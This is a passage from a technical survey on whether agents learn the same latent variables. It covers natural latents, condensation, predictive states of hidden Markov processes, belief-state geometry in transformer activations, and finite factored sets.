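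The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction. If we use strings of n bits and a probability of 1/2ᵏ instead of 1/2⁵⁰, the divergence is about k bits, the errors are about n/2ᵏ, and the latents differ by n bits. So a divergence that is small compared with the size of the latents does not guarantee that natural latents are similar. The inequality does not help, because it evaluates both latents under one distribution of X. When the agents' distributions differ, no coupling over the observables exists.

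Whether Alice and Bob make nearly equal predictions is open to question. Fifty bits is little compared with a million, but on the most obvious question about the channel, whether the strings match, Alice is almost certain that they do and Bob is almost certain that they don't. The post itself suggests that the measure may be at fault, since a "small" divergence does not make two distributions close in any intuitive sense. It also expresses reluctance to give the measure up, because of the hope of connecting the theory to thermodynamics.

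Several readers doubted that the result was a problem. One argued that a small amount of evidence *should* sometimes change an agent's concepts drastically, as when a short paper settles which of two theories of the brain is correct. Another expected such jumps, comparing them to phase changes in physics, but hoped they would be rare. Readers were also unsure whether two agents trained on somewhat different data would ever differ the way Alice and Bob do here.

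The most useful reply was that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis and then weigh the hypotheses, rather than derive one latent for the whole mixture. This works well in the example if the latent is the string itself when X1 and X2 match, and "blank" when they don't. Given this latent, the two parts are almost exactly independent under either agent's distribution. Given X1 alone, the only uncertainty about the latent is whether the strings match, which is less than a trillionth of a bit for both agents. The same function of the data is therefore an excellent natural latent for both Alice and Bob, even though they disagree about how often it will be blank.

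The counterexample still stands, because the definition doesn't require either agent to choose this latent. Bob loses only a billionth of a bit by ignoring the case where the channel works, and Alice loses equally little by ignoring the case where it is broken. Approximate naturalness allows losses this small, so each agent can ignore the case the other expects.

The post proposes a similar repair. If each agent builds a latent by resampling every part of X given the other parts, the two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about X, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies. An addendum extends this to any pair of distributions, with a bound that gets worse as the number of parts grows. More than a year later, Wentworth and Lorell still accepted that their theorems are not always robust when agents agree only approximately about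 the observables. They added that another version of the theory, based on Solomonoff induction, which favours hypotheses with the shortest computer programs, is robust in this case.

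## Condensation: latent variables sorted by what they explain

A natural latent must account for everything the observables share, and each observable alone must determine it. Sometimes no single variable can do both. Let A, B and C be independent fair bits, and let X1 be the pair (A, C), X2 the pair (A, B) and X3 the pair (B, C). Any two observables share a bit, but no bit is common to all three. The only latent that each observable determines is therefore a constant, which does not explain why they are related. The obvious description has three latents, A, B and C, one for each pair of observables.

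In 2025 Sam Eisenstat published a theory called condensation that allows such descriptions. An agent has a collection of latents, each tagged with the observables it helps to reconstruct. In the example, A has the tag {1, 2}, B has {2, 3} and C has {1, 3}. Eisenstat defines a score for how well a collection is organized, and proves that two agents whose collections score well enough have closely related latents.

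### The conditioned score

Demski (2025), in a review titled *Condensation*, explains the score using the analogy of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the clerks keep the answers in notebooks. Each notebook has a tag listing the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook whose tag includes any of the visitor's questions. The score counts the total amount of text fetched, but not the storage used or the clerk's thinking.

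In the probabilistic version, the questions are about the observables, the notebooks are latents, and entropy replaces the length of the text. There is one latent Λ_S for every non-empty set S of observables, although most of them are usually constant. The latents with i in their tags must together determine Xᵢ. For a set Q of observables that a visitor asks about, the conditioned score is

χ(Q) = Σ H(Λ_S | all Λ_T with T wider than S)

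The sum runs over every tag S that shares a member with Q, and "T wider than S" means that T contains all of S and at least one other member. Any tag wider than S also overlaps Q, so the clerk has already fetched the wider notebooks and can use them to shorten the narrower ones. As Demski puts it, a notebook on fluid mechanics may be impossible to understand without the one on differential equations.

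The fetched latents determine the observables in Q, written X_Q, so χ(Q) is at least H(X_Q). A collection is a perfect condensation if the two are equal for every Q.

### A topic and three words

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Three words are then chosen independently, each equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Each word has 2 bits of entropy, one from the topic and one from the choice within it. Because the words share a topic, two words together have 3 bits and all three have 4.

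The table gives the cost in bits of several questions under four schemes.

| Scheme | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each whole word under its own tag | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one latent with the tag {1, 2, 3} | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic under {2, 3}, whole word 1 under {1}, word bits under {2} and {3} | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
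| Topic under {1, 2, 3}, word bits under {1}, {2} and {3} | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the last scheme is perfect. Storing the topic by itself helps when visitors ask about several words at once, because the clerk would otherwise fetch it more than once. If visitors always asked about one word at a time, storing each word separately would be just as good. Keeping everything in one latent avoids the repetition, but the clerk must then fetch as much for a question about one word as for a question about all three. The misplaced topic in the fourth row makes the clerk fetch more only for questions that combine word 1 with another word.

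### Why a perfect score fixes the coupling

Demski points out that the latents can be defined on a larger probability space than the observables, because a new concept need not be definable in terms of old ones. Alice and Bob may therefore extend the space in different ways, as they did for the coin. Kirchner notes that the precise statement of Eisenstat's agreement theorem concerns amalgamations of two latent variable models, which are couplings over the observables. The theorem therefore requires only that some distribution extends both models, so Alice and Bob need not have started with the same space.

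Many couplings may extend both models, but a perfect score leaves only one. Let Λ_Q stand for all the latents that a clerk fetches to answer Q. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) splits the excess cost into two parts:

χ(Q) − H(X_Q) = H(Λ_Q | X_Q) + D(Q)

The first part is the uncertainty about the fetched latents that remains once the observables in Q are known. The second, D(Q), is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures dependence among the fetched latents that those with wider tags do not explain. The formula holds because Λ_Q determines X_Q, so H(Λ_Q) = H(X_Q) + H(Λ_Q | X_Q), and D(Q) is the score minus H(Λ_Q).

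Neither part can be negative, so both are zero when the score is perfect. The observables then determine every latent, and by the rule from the start of the report, only one coupling is possible. The larger space causes no problem because a perfect condensation uses none of the added randomness. If Alice adds a private coin toss to her topic latent, every question requires one more bit. The stochastic definition of natural latents has no such penalty, so it allows two agents to have unrelated private noise.

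Since Q can be a single observable, each latent must be a function of each observable in its tag individually. For example, any one of the three words reveals the topic. Gillen and Chiang (2026) report in *A summary of condensation* that a collection is a perfect condensation exactly when it meets this condition and each latent depends directly only on latents with wider tags.

They also show how demanding this is with an example of 36 points in a plane, arranged in four clusters that form two groups. Latents for the positions and shapes of the clusters score much better than a model that generates the whole picture from one random vector. Their score is still not perfect, because one point indicates only roughly where its cluster is.

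### Why agreement is cumulative

Two perfect condensations can have different latents under the same tag. Suppose the topic is 0 for animals and 1 for tools, and the word bit is 0 for "cat" and "hammer" and 1 for "dog" and "saw". Alice uses the perfect scheme from the table. Bob replaces the bit for word 1 with the exclusive-or of that bit and the topic, which is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. His new bit is 0 for "cat" and "saw" and 1 for "dog" and "hammer".

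Bob can still reconstruct word 1 by combining his new bit with the topic to recover Alice's bit. The new bit also has an entropy of 1 bit given the topic, so all his scores remain perfect. But his latent under the tag {1} is independent of hers, even though the words fix the relation between the two.

But the difference disappears if we include the topic. Alice's bit and the topic together specify word 1, and so do Bob's bit and the topic. Eisenstat's theorem for perfect condensations applies to such combinations. For any tag, all of Alice's latents with that tag or a wider one are together a function of Bob's corresponding latents, and vice versa.

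For a pair of observables, we can prove this with the inequality for natural latents. Let U be the combination of all Alice's latents with both 1 and 2 in their tags, and let U′ be the same for Bob. Either X1 or X2 alone determines U, so U is redundant. In Bob's model, X1 is a function of the latents with 1 in their tags, and X2 is a function of those with 2. These two groups are independent given the latents they share, which make up U′. So U′ mediates between X1 and X2, and U is therefore a function of U′. Swapping Alice and Bob shows that U′ is also a function of U.

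Repeating the argument covers tags with more numbers. Suppose U consists of Alice's latents with 1, 2 and 3 in their tags. By the previous argument, U is a function of Bob's latents with both 1 and 2 in their tags. It is also a function of his latents with 3 in their tags, because X3 determines U. These two groups are independent given his latents with all three numbers in their tags, so U is a function of those latents.

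Gillen and Chiang derive the agreement of natural latents as a special case. Alice tags her natural latent with all the observables, gives each observable its own narrow tag, and leaves every other latent constant. This is a perfect condensation, because the latents needed to answer any question have a total entropy equal to that of the natural latent plus whatever entropy remains in the question's observables once the natural latent is known. Bob does the same with his. No tag is wider than the set of all observables, so the cumulative theorem applies to the two natural latents alone, and each is a function of the other.

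Conversely, they extract many natural latents from one condensation. For any group of observables, they combine all the latents that contribute to more than one member of the group. The combination is a mediator, but recovering it may require all but one of the observables. In the example with A, B and C, the combination consists of all three bits, which can be determined from any two of the observables but not from any single one. For X1 and X2 alone, the bit A is a natural latent in the strict sense.

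### Imperfect condensations

Some distributions have no perfect condensation. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 be their exclusive-or. A latent with two or more observables in its tag would have to be a function of each one, but any two are independent, so the latent must be constant. That leaves a separate latent for each observable. Answering a question about all three then takes 3 bits, although they have only 2 bits of entropy. Demski attributes such failures to negative interaction information, which occurs when learning a third variable increases the information that two others share.

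An agent could instead store X1 under {1, 3} and X2 under {2, 3}, with no separate latent for X3. Every question then takes the fewest possible bits to answer, except one about X3 alone, which takes 2 bits instead of 1. Demski notes that when a perfect condensation exists, it does not matter which questions are common, but here it does. If Alice's visitors usually ask about all three bits, she should choose this scheme, while Bob should keep three separate latents if his visitors usually ask about X3. Their latents then differ because their visitors ask different questions, even though Alice and Bob agree on every probability.

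If both agents come close to a perfect score, their latents must still be closely related. Suppose no question costs either agent more than ε bits above the minimum, and let U and U′ again be the combinations for the pair {1, 2}. The inequality for natural latents gives

H(U | U′) ≤ I(X1; X2 | U′) + H(U | X1) + H(U | X2) ≤ 3ε

As before, this bound holds in every coupling. Repeating the argument adds at most 2ε for each further observable in the tag.

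Eisenstat's objectivity theorem, Theorem 6.8 of the 2025 paper, is more flexible. Gillen and Chiang explain that it lets us compare Alice's latents with a somewhat larger set of Bob's latents than the exact counterpart, to capture information that has leaked into neighbouring latents. The bound again adds the unexplained dependence in one model to the uncertainty about the latents in the other.

A small ε is still a strict requirement, because it applies to questions about a single observable. Suppose the observables are many flips of Alice's coin, which lands on the side it is biased toward with probability 3/4. Including the bias as a latent adds 1 bit and saves 0.19 bits per flip, so questions about six or more flips take fewer bits. But a question about one flip now takes 1.81 bits instead of 1. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) says that condensation identifies the bias as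 the one latent behind a series of flips. That is reasonable if the questions are about long runs, but a perfect score excludes the bias because no single flip reveals it.

### Almost perfect condensation

*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) relaxes the requirement. An almost perfect condensation has a limit on its size. Each latent, together with those above it, must be reconstructible from any set of more than a certain number of the observables in its tag. The latents must also explain nearly all the dependence between groups of them. The lean meets the reconstruction condition if the required number of flips is large enough, since 50 flips leave less than a thousandth of a bit of uncertainty about it.

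*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* proves that near-perfect scores imply both conditions. The converse requires a stronger reconstruction condition. We would expect this from the example of the lean, since many flips determine it but a single flip does not.

Eisenstat's main example is a collection of dice whose biases are random. Each observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice, and each die contributes to many observations. The latents are the biases, plus one latent per observation for its remaining detail. The example works only if different dice contribute to clearly different sets of observations. If two dice always appeared together, it would be impossible to tell from the sums which die had which bias, and Alice and Bob could assign the two biases in opposite ways.

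Eisenstat calls a condensation well-separated if its latents have sufficiently different tags, leaving aside those that affect a single observable. Without giving full statements or proofs, he describes what the objectivity theorem should then imply:

- If Alice's and Bob's condensations are both well-separated, their latents correspond one to one.
- If only Alice's is well-separated, Bob's latents fall into groups, and each group corresponds to one of hers.
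- If neither is, a small set of Bob's latents still determines each of Alice's, and vice versa.

A random walk illustrates the weakest of these relations. Let the observables be the positions of a walker who moves one step up or down with equal probability at each of 100 times. Alice picks a time near the middle and uses the walker's position then as her top latent. Given that position, the earlier and later parts of the walk are independent. She then picks a time within each part, and continues until she has divided the whole walk. Bob does the same but picks different times. Both collections of latents explain the dependence between the positions exactly, whatever times they choose.

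Suppose Alice's first cut is at time 50 and Bob's is at time 40. Her top latent has an entropy of about 3.9 bits, and 2.7 bits remain if we know only Bob's top latent. If he later cuts at 60, knowing both positions reduces this to 2.2 bits. If he also cuts at 48 and 52, knowing those positions too leaves less than 1 bit. No single latent of Bob's at a similar scale matches Alice's, but a few of them together nearly determine it. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best result possible for the random walk, and whether it extends to models of magnets near their critical temperature, which have structure at every scale.

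The separation requirement also causes problems for ordinary objects. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's overall shape and another the shape of a branch. If the number of points needed to reconstruct a latent is small, a few points close together may not reveal the tree's shape. If the number is large, the branch may have too few points to separate the two latents. Eisenstat suggests replacing the number of points with a rule about how widely the points are scattered. The agents would then also have to agree on the rule, and he says it would be more satisfying if the rule were approximately unique.

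### Scoring the features of language models

Eisenstat's paper gives no method for finding good latents. Kirchner tried to compute the score for latents taken from neural networks, starting with a tiny language model trained on the topic-and-words data. A weighted sum of the model's internal values recovered the topic perfectly, but this did not determine which words belonged in the topic's tag. Kirchner tagged each feature with the words it correlated with, which gave the topic the correct tag.

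In larger tests, Kirchner ran 50,000 short sequences through a model and extracted features in several ways. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find features of which only a few are active at a time, and principal component analysis finds the directions in which the model's internal values vary most. Random directions served as a control. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable and compared the scores with the score for storing every word.

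On artificial data with seven known concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible improvement. It scored best when each feature was active 15% of the time, the concepts' true frequency. It also came first on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature detected "once upon a time there was a".

Principal component analysis clearly outperformed the autoencoder on sequences in which the first of five random words appeared again at the end. The shared concept was the identity of the first word, which takes 5.6 bits to specify because there were 50 possible words. The autoencoder's top features each identified one particular word, so four of them could convey only about 0.6 bits. Each principal component was active for about a fifth of the words, and four such features can convey up to 2.9 bits. The score therefore depends partly on whether the extraction method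 suits the kind of concept in the data.

Kirchner also reports about a dozen choices in the procedure, some without principled justification, and notes that the number of possible tags doubles with every added word. More importantly, Kirchner did not test whether two collections with good scores agree. The experiments show that the score can rank ways of describing one network, but they are not evidence that different networks learn the same concepts. Kirchner proposes training two sparse autoencoders from different random starts and comparing their latents and tags.

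### How objective the latents are

According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective because it suggests a universally correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming that such a representation exists. Demski observes that the mathematics does not fit this aim, because it gives conditions under which there *is* a correct set of latents, up to relabelling. Gillen and Chiang prefer to call such latents "inter-subjective", because the result requires the agents to have similar observations and share other assumptions.

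One such assumption is the choice of observables. Eisenstat calls them "given variables" because, as Demski explains, dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Kirchner found no useful shared latents in random 12-word passages from the web when the observables were word positions, but suggests that grammatical units such as phrases might work better. If one agent divided a text by word position and another divided it by grammatical unit, they would be condensing different variables, so the agreement theorem would not apply to them.

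*Condensation and relevance* says people must agree that the given variables exist, but not on every question about them. The theorem requires more agreement than that, because its scores are entropies under one distribution. Suppose Bob thinks each of the three words has its own independent topic. Storing each word separately is then perfect under his probabilities, so he doesn't need a shared topic latent. Alice does need one, because she thinks the words share a topic.

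The rule for fetching notebooks is another shared assumption, and Demski finds it hard to justify except by the results it makes possible. If a clerk could use an index to choose what to fetch, the most efficient arrangement would be to compress the answer to each question separately and fetch only that answer. Even a question about two words would have its own notebook, so the topic would no longer need one. Counting storage as well as retrieval would make shared notebooks useful again, but the best arrangement would then depend on the relative weight given to each. Two agents who weighted them differently could organize the same data differently, and Eisenstat's theorem does not cover that case.

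## The hidden states of a process observed over time

Natural latents and condensation both require the agents to divide the observables in the same way. At any moment, time divides a sequence of symbols, such as the letters of a text, into the past (the symbols so far) and the future (the rest). An agent can then posit two different kinds of state.

One kind generates the sequence. A hidden Markov model has a set of hidden states, and at each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A simple example has two states:

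- State A always emits 1. It then stays in A or moves to B, with equal probability.
- State B either emits 1 and stays in B, or emits 0 and returns to A, with equal probability.

Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, analyse this process with 0 and 1 swapped.

The other kind of state summarizes the past. Two pasts belong to the same predictive state (physicists say "causal state") if they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

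In the example, an observer who sees a 0 knows that the process has just returned to A. Suppose n ones follow. The process may have stayed in A throughout, or it may have moved to B at any one of the n steps. These n + 1 histories are equally likely, because each consists of n steps that each had probability 1/2. All but one end in B, so the probability of being in B is n/(n + 1), and the probability that the next symbol is 0 is half that.

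| Ones since the last 0 | Chance of being in B | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 5/11 |

Every value of n gives a different forecast, so a model with two hidden states produces infinitely many predictive states. This happens because a 1 emitted from state A can lead to either state. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) notes that any model of this process needs infinitely many states if the current state and the next symbol must determine the next state.

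### The simplest summary of the past

James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced this theory in 1989. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes the theory's aim as finding the coarsest division of pasts that still gives optimal predictions. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in *Computational Mechanics* (1999) that the predictive states are this division.

Their argument compares predictive states with any rival function of the past that predicts equally well. Suppose one value of the rival covered two pasts with different forecasts. Someone who knew only that value would have to average the two forecasts, and the result would be more uncertain than the separate forecasts are on average. The rival would then predict less well, contrary to the assumption. It can therefore split predictive states but never merge them, so the predictive state is a function of the rival. The rival's entropy is at least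 as high, and if the two entropies are equal and finite, the rival is a relabelling of the predictive states.

A predictive state is a function of the past, which makes it a determined latent. The observables therefore fix its relation to any other latent. If Alice and Bob both use the simplest summary of the past that predicts the whole future, their latents also match.

The proof requires exact prediction of futures of every length. An agent with limited memory might treat all runs of ten or more ones alike, since they cover less than 1% of the record and give nearly the same forecast. Another might group all runs of eight or more. Their summaries would differ slightly, but they would make almost the same predictions.

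The theorem also compares only functions of the past, and the hidden state is not a function of the past. The process spends half its time in each hidden state over a long record, so the hidden state has an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 2.71 bits for the predictive state. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) makes the general point that models of this kind can be more compact as generators, although the data do not determine their internal state. If Alice looks for the simplest generator and Bob for the simplest predictor, they will find different latents.

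The hidden states also depend on the direction of time. Bob reads the record backwards and summarizes the future to infer the past. Marzen and Crutchfield show that his states are the possible numbers of ones until the next 0, while Alice's are the possible numbers since the last 0. Past and future are independent given either count, and the full record determines both counts. But knowing Alice's count reduces the uncertainty about Bob's only from 2.71 bits to 2.56.

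### What the full record leaves open

The past alone leaves the hidden state uncertain, but a later 0 provides more information because only B can emit a 0. We might hope the full record, past and future, determines the hidden state at every step.

Observing more symbols does not always reveal the hidden states. Consider a run of n ones between two zeros. The process started the run in state A and ended it in state B, so it switched exactly once, while emitting one of the n ones. Whenever the switch happened, the history consists of n + 1 choices, each with probability 1/2, so its probability is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. All n moments are therefore equally likely. In a run of three ones, the switch may have come with the first, second or third, and further symbols provide no evidence about which.

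Suppose Alice and Bob use this exact model and each assigns a complete history of hidden states to the same record. Under the conditionally independent coupling, they place the switch in a run of three at the same moment a third of the time, and their hidden states agree at 79% of the steps over the whole record. If Bob's switch is late whenever Alice's is early, they agree at 67% of the steps. Under another coupling, they always agree. All three couplings fit the record equally well.

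A longer record does not help determine the hidden history, because each new run brings a new switch. The average run leaves about 1.3 bits of uncertainty about its switch, so the total uncertainty grows in proportion to the record's length. By contrast, more flips of one coin narrowed down its bias because the bias stayed the same.

### Belief states in trained networks

Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. Most are transformers, neural networks that pass a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, through a series of layers. These numbers, or activations, are a function of the tokens so far, so they cannot reveal a hidden state that those tokens leave uncertain. They could, however, contain the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given those tokens.

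Bayes' rule gives the belief state step by step. Let η be the current list of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that state i emits x and moves to state j. After the symbol x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example with A and B, the belief is (1/(n + 1), n/(n + 1)), which carries the same information as the predictive state.

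Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers represent beliefs about a process's hidden state. They trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3, a model with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state, and the beliefs that Mess3 sequences produce form a fractal within it. They used linear regression to predict these beliefs from weighted sums of the transformer's activations, and found the fractal in a plane within the 64-dimensional residual stream. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it vanished when they shuffled which belief went with which sequence.

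For Mess3, the next-token probabilities contain the same information as the belief, so the network might have represented only those probabilities. A second process, which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or, can distinguish these possibilities because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between beliefs (R², the share of variance explained, was 0.95) and followed distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (0.31). The beliefs were represented only across all the layers combined, because the last layer no longer needs distinctions that do not affect the next token.

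Later experiments used models that had not been trained on such sequences. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 tokens from each of 40 hidden Markov models. Once a language model's predictions had settled, linear regression recovered the beliefs from its activations with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing the represented belief with another shifted the predictions to match the new belief, but inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect.

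These language models were still imperfect predictors. The main one, Qwen3.5-9B, typically did about as well as a forecaster that uses only the last four or so tokens, even though its activations contained more information than those tokens provide. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the part of the belief that does not affect the next token influences later predictions.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary language. The researchers steered a teacher model through a cycle of eight hidden states while it wrote documents, then trained a student on the text. The student's activations tracked, with some noise, an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state. But a control network that had seen the same eight states without learning how they follow one another came within about 0.08 of the student's R². Most of the match therefore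 came from recognizing the current state in the text rather than from learning the order of the states.

### Models that are not ordinary hidden Markov models

Finding a belief state in a network doesn't establish that the network has adopted particular hidden states, even though a belief state looks like a belief about them. Processes whose most compact model has no ordinary hidden states show why.

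The probability of a future string w is ηT⁽ʷ⁾**1**, where T⁽ʷ⁾ is the product of the matrices for its symbols. A *generalized* hidden Markov model keeps this formula but allows negative numbers in η and the matrices, as long as no string receives a negative probability. These negative numbers resemble the negative weights that reproduced the hat with two tickets. Some generalized models describe a repeatedly measured quantum system, and others do not correspond to any finite quantum system.

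In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained four types of network on four processes. One process, the Bloch Walk, needs only one quantum bit of memory, but no ordinary hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate it. Another, the Moon process, has a three-dimensional generalized model but no finite quantum model. The networks store real numbers, which need not be probabilities of hidden states, and neither the networks nor the data were physically quantum.

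For each process, the researchers fitted a linear map plus a constant from the activations to the belief vectors of the most compact model. They then compared the angles between pairs of fitted vectors with the angles that model predicts. For comparison, they repeated the analysis with an ordinary Markov model whose state is the last three tokens.

| Process | R² with the most compact model | R² with the three-token model |
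|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

The table covers transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time. The other two types of network also fitted the compact models well. The results are strong evidence against the three-token model, but not against every ordinary model, because the networks read sequences of only eight tokens, and a large enough finite model can reproduce any distribution over sequences of a fixed length.

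### What different minimal models have in common

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a generalized model of the same process, and both models use the smallest possible number of dimensions, d. Riechers and colleagues state that their belief vectors must then be related by a linear map. To see why, choose d future strings whose probabilities determine Alice's vector η. Those probabilities are ηF for some invertible matrix F. Bob assigns the same strings the probabilities η′F′, and F′ must also be invertible. Since the agents agree on all predictions, ηF = η′F′, and therefore

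η′ = ηFF′⁻¹

The same matrix FF′⁻¹ works for every past.

In the example with A and B, Bob needs no hidden states. He keeps one number z, the probability that the next symbol is 0. After a 0 he resets z to 0, and after a 1 he replaces it with 1/(4(1 − z)). This gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, as in the table of forecasts. His z is always half of Alice's probability for B, so each can calculate the other's number from their own.

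A linear map preserves which pasts have the same forecast, and it also preserves mixtures. Alice's probabilities for B after zero, one and two 1s are 0, 1/2 and 2/3, and Bob's values of z are 0, 1/4 and 1/3. In both lists, the middle number lies three quarters of the way from the first to the last. This is because the process's entire future after one 1 has a forecast that is a mixture of the other two, with weight 1/4 on the forecast after zero 1s and 3/4 on the forecast after two.

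Distances, angles and the corners of the triangle of beliefs, which are the hidden states, can all change. Two ordinary models of Mess3 show this. In the version that Riechers and colleagues used, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state then emits its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. Alice's latent is the state that emitted the last token, and Bob's is the state that will emit the next one. If Alice assigns probability a to some state, Bob assigns it 0.85a + 0.05, so Bob's fractal is a copy of Alice's that is 15% smaller.

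If linear regression recovers one of these fractals exactly, it also recovers the other. So finding the fractal in a network is evidence about the network's forecasts, but does not show which hidden states, if any, it uses. The angles in the experiment have a similar limitation, because the researchers measured them after fitting the activations to a chosen model's coordinates.

### Beliefs about several processes at once

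Even networks that predict well do not always use the most compact linear model. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combines five independent processes into a single stream, with one token for each combination of their outputs. Each process needs a belief vector of three numbers. A joint belief about all five needs 3⁵ = 243 numbers, which vary in 242 dimensions because normalization removes one. Five separate beliefs vary in only 10 dimensions.

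The transformer learned the separate beliefs. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in its activations, whereas the joint belief would have required 135. Wider networks gave similar results. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the finding to processes that influence each other, and reports that researchers could alter a network's belief about one process separately from its other beliefs.

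If Alice uses the joint belief and Bob uses the five separate ones, each can still compute the other's. But Alice's numbers are products of Bob's, which no linear map can compute from his separate beliefs. The two agents group pasts identically, so they have the same predictive states, but their linear geometries differ. Uniqueness up to a linear map therefore holds for the most compact linear models, and a network may learn another arrangement. The network's design also affects the intermediate steps. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that transformers update beliefs in parallel, partial steps that are constrained by the architecture.

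Networks can favor separate beliefs for a time even when these are less accurate. In another experiment, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so the correct beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and separate beliefs lose information. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With enough noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information. During the compressed phase, a network may treat two pasts as equivalent even though their correct forecasts differ, so copies of the network stopped at different points in training could group the same pasts differently.

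## Time order inferred without a fixed sample space

Alice and Bob could divide a stream of symbols into past and future because they saw the symbols arrive in order. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) tries to infer from probabilities alone which variable comes first. The method draws only conclusions that hold in every hidden sample space compatible with the evidence, so it does not require Alice and Bob to agree on what lies behind the observations.

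The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already shown how to infer causal order from statistics, given a list of variables. Garrabrant objects that the inference depends heavily on which variables are listed. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may then reason from the wrong list. Garrabrant therefore starts with only a set of outcomes and treats every function on it as a variable. Many of these variables are functions of one another, which Pearl's basic method cannot handle, so Garrabrant replaces Pearl's diagrams of arrows with a different structure.

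### Factors and histories

A factorization arranges a set of outcomes as a grid. Its axes, the factors, are variables with at least two values each, and every choice of one value per factor picks out exactly one outcome. Take the four outcomes of two bits, and let X be the first bit, Y the second, and Z their exclusive-or. X and Y form a factorization because together they specify the outcome. So do X and Z, and Y and Z. The only other factorization has a single factor with four values. Larger sets can have many more factorizations, and a set of 12 outcomes has more than 13 million.

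The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. If the factors are X and Z, and computing Y requires both, then the history of X is {X} and the history of Y is {X, Z}.

Every variable has a single smallest set of factors that determines it. Suppose two sets of factors, C and D, each determine the variable, and outcomes s and t agree on every factor that C and D share. The grid has no gaps, so it contains an outcome r that agrees with s on C and with t on all other factors. Then r also agrees with t on D. The variable therefore has the same value at s, r and t, so the shared factors are enough to determine it.

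Garrabrant builds two relations from histories:

- Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common.
- X is *before* Y if the history of Y contains the history of X, and *strictly before* Y if it also contains some other factor.

*Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk Garrabrant gave at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with the Game of Life, where each cell lives or dies at every step depending on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the starting states of the cells. The history of a cell's state is a block of nine starting cells after one step and 25 after two. One state is before another if its block lies inside the other's.

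Here, "before" means only that one person's knowledge depends on some but not all of the sources that another's depends on, and it does not have to mean "causes". If Alice opens three sealed envelopes and Bob opens those three and seven more, what Alice learns is strictly before what Bob learns, even if Bob opened his first and they never spoke.

### From histories to probabilities

Garrabrant's main theorem connects orthogonality to independence:

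*Two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every distribution that makes the factors independent of one another.*

Variables with disjoint histories are functions of separate groups of independent factors, so they are independent. To prove the converse, Garrabrant writes independence as an equation between polynomials in the probabilities of the factors' values. If the equation holds for all such probabilities, the two polynomials are identical, and he shows from the way they factor that the histories are disjoint.

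The theorem also covers conditional independence, but conditioning can enlarge a history. Suppose the factors are two coin flips and we learn that they match. The first flip now carries information about the second, so its conditional history includes both. In general, a variable's conditional history is the smallest set of factors that determines the variable within the known event, provided the event places no joint constraint on factors inside and outside the set.

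### A conclusion that holds in every model

A model of the observed outcomes is a factored set and a map from its outcomes to the observed ones. Several of the set's outcomes can map to the same observed outcome, so a model can contain latent variables. If independent factors reproduce the observed probabilities, the model's probability space is an extension of the observed one. If one model fits the evidence, infinitely many do, because we can always add a factor that doesn't affect the observed outcome. Garrabrant counts a time order as inferred only if it holds in every model that fits the evidence.

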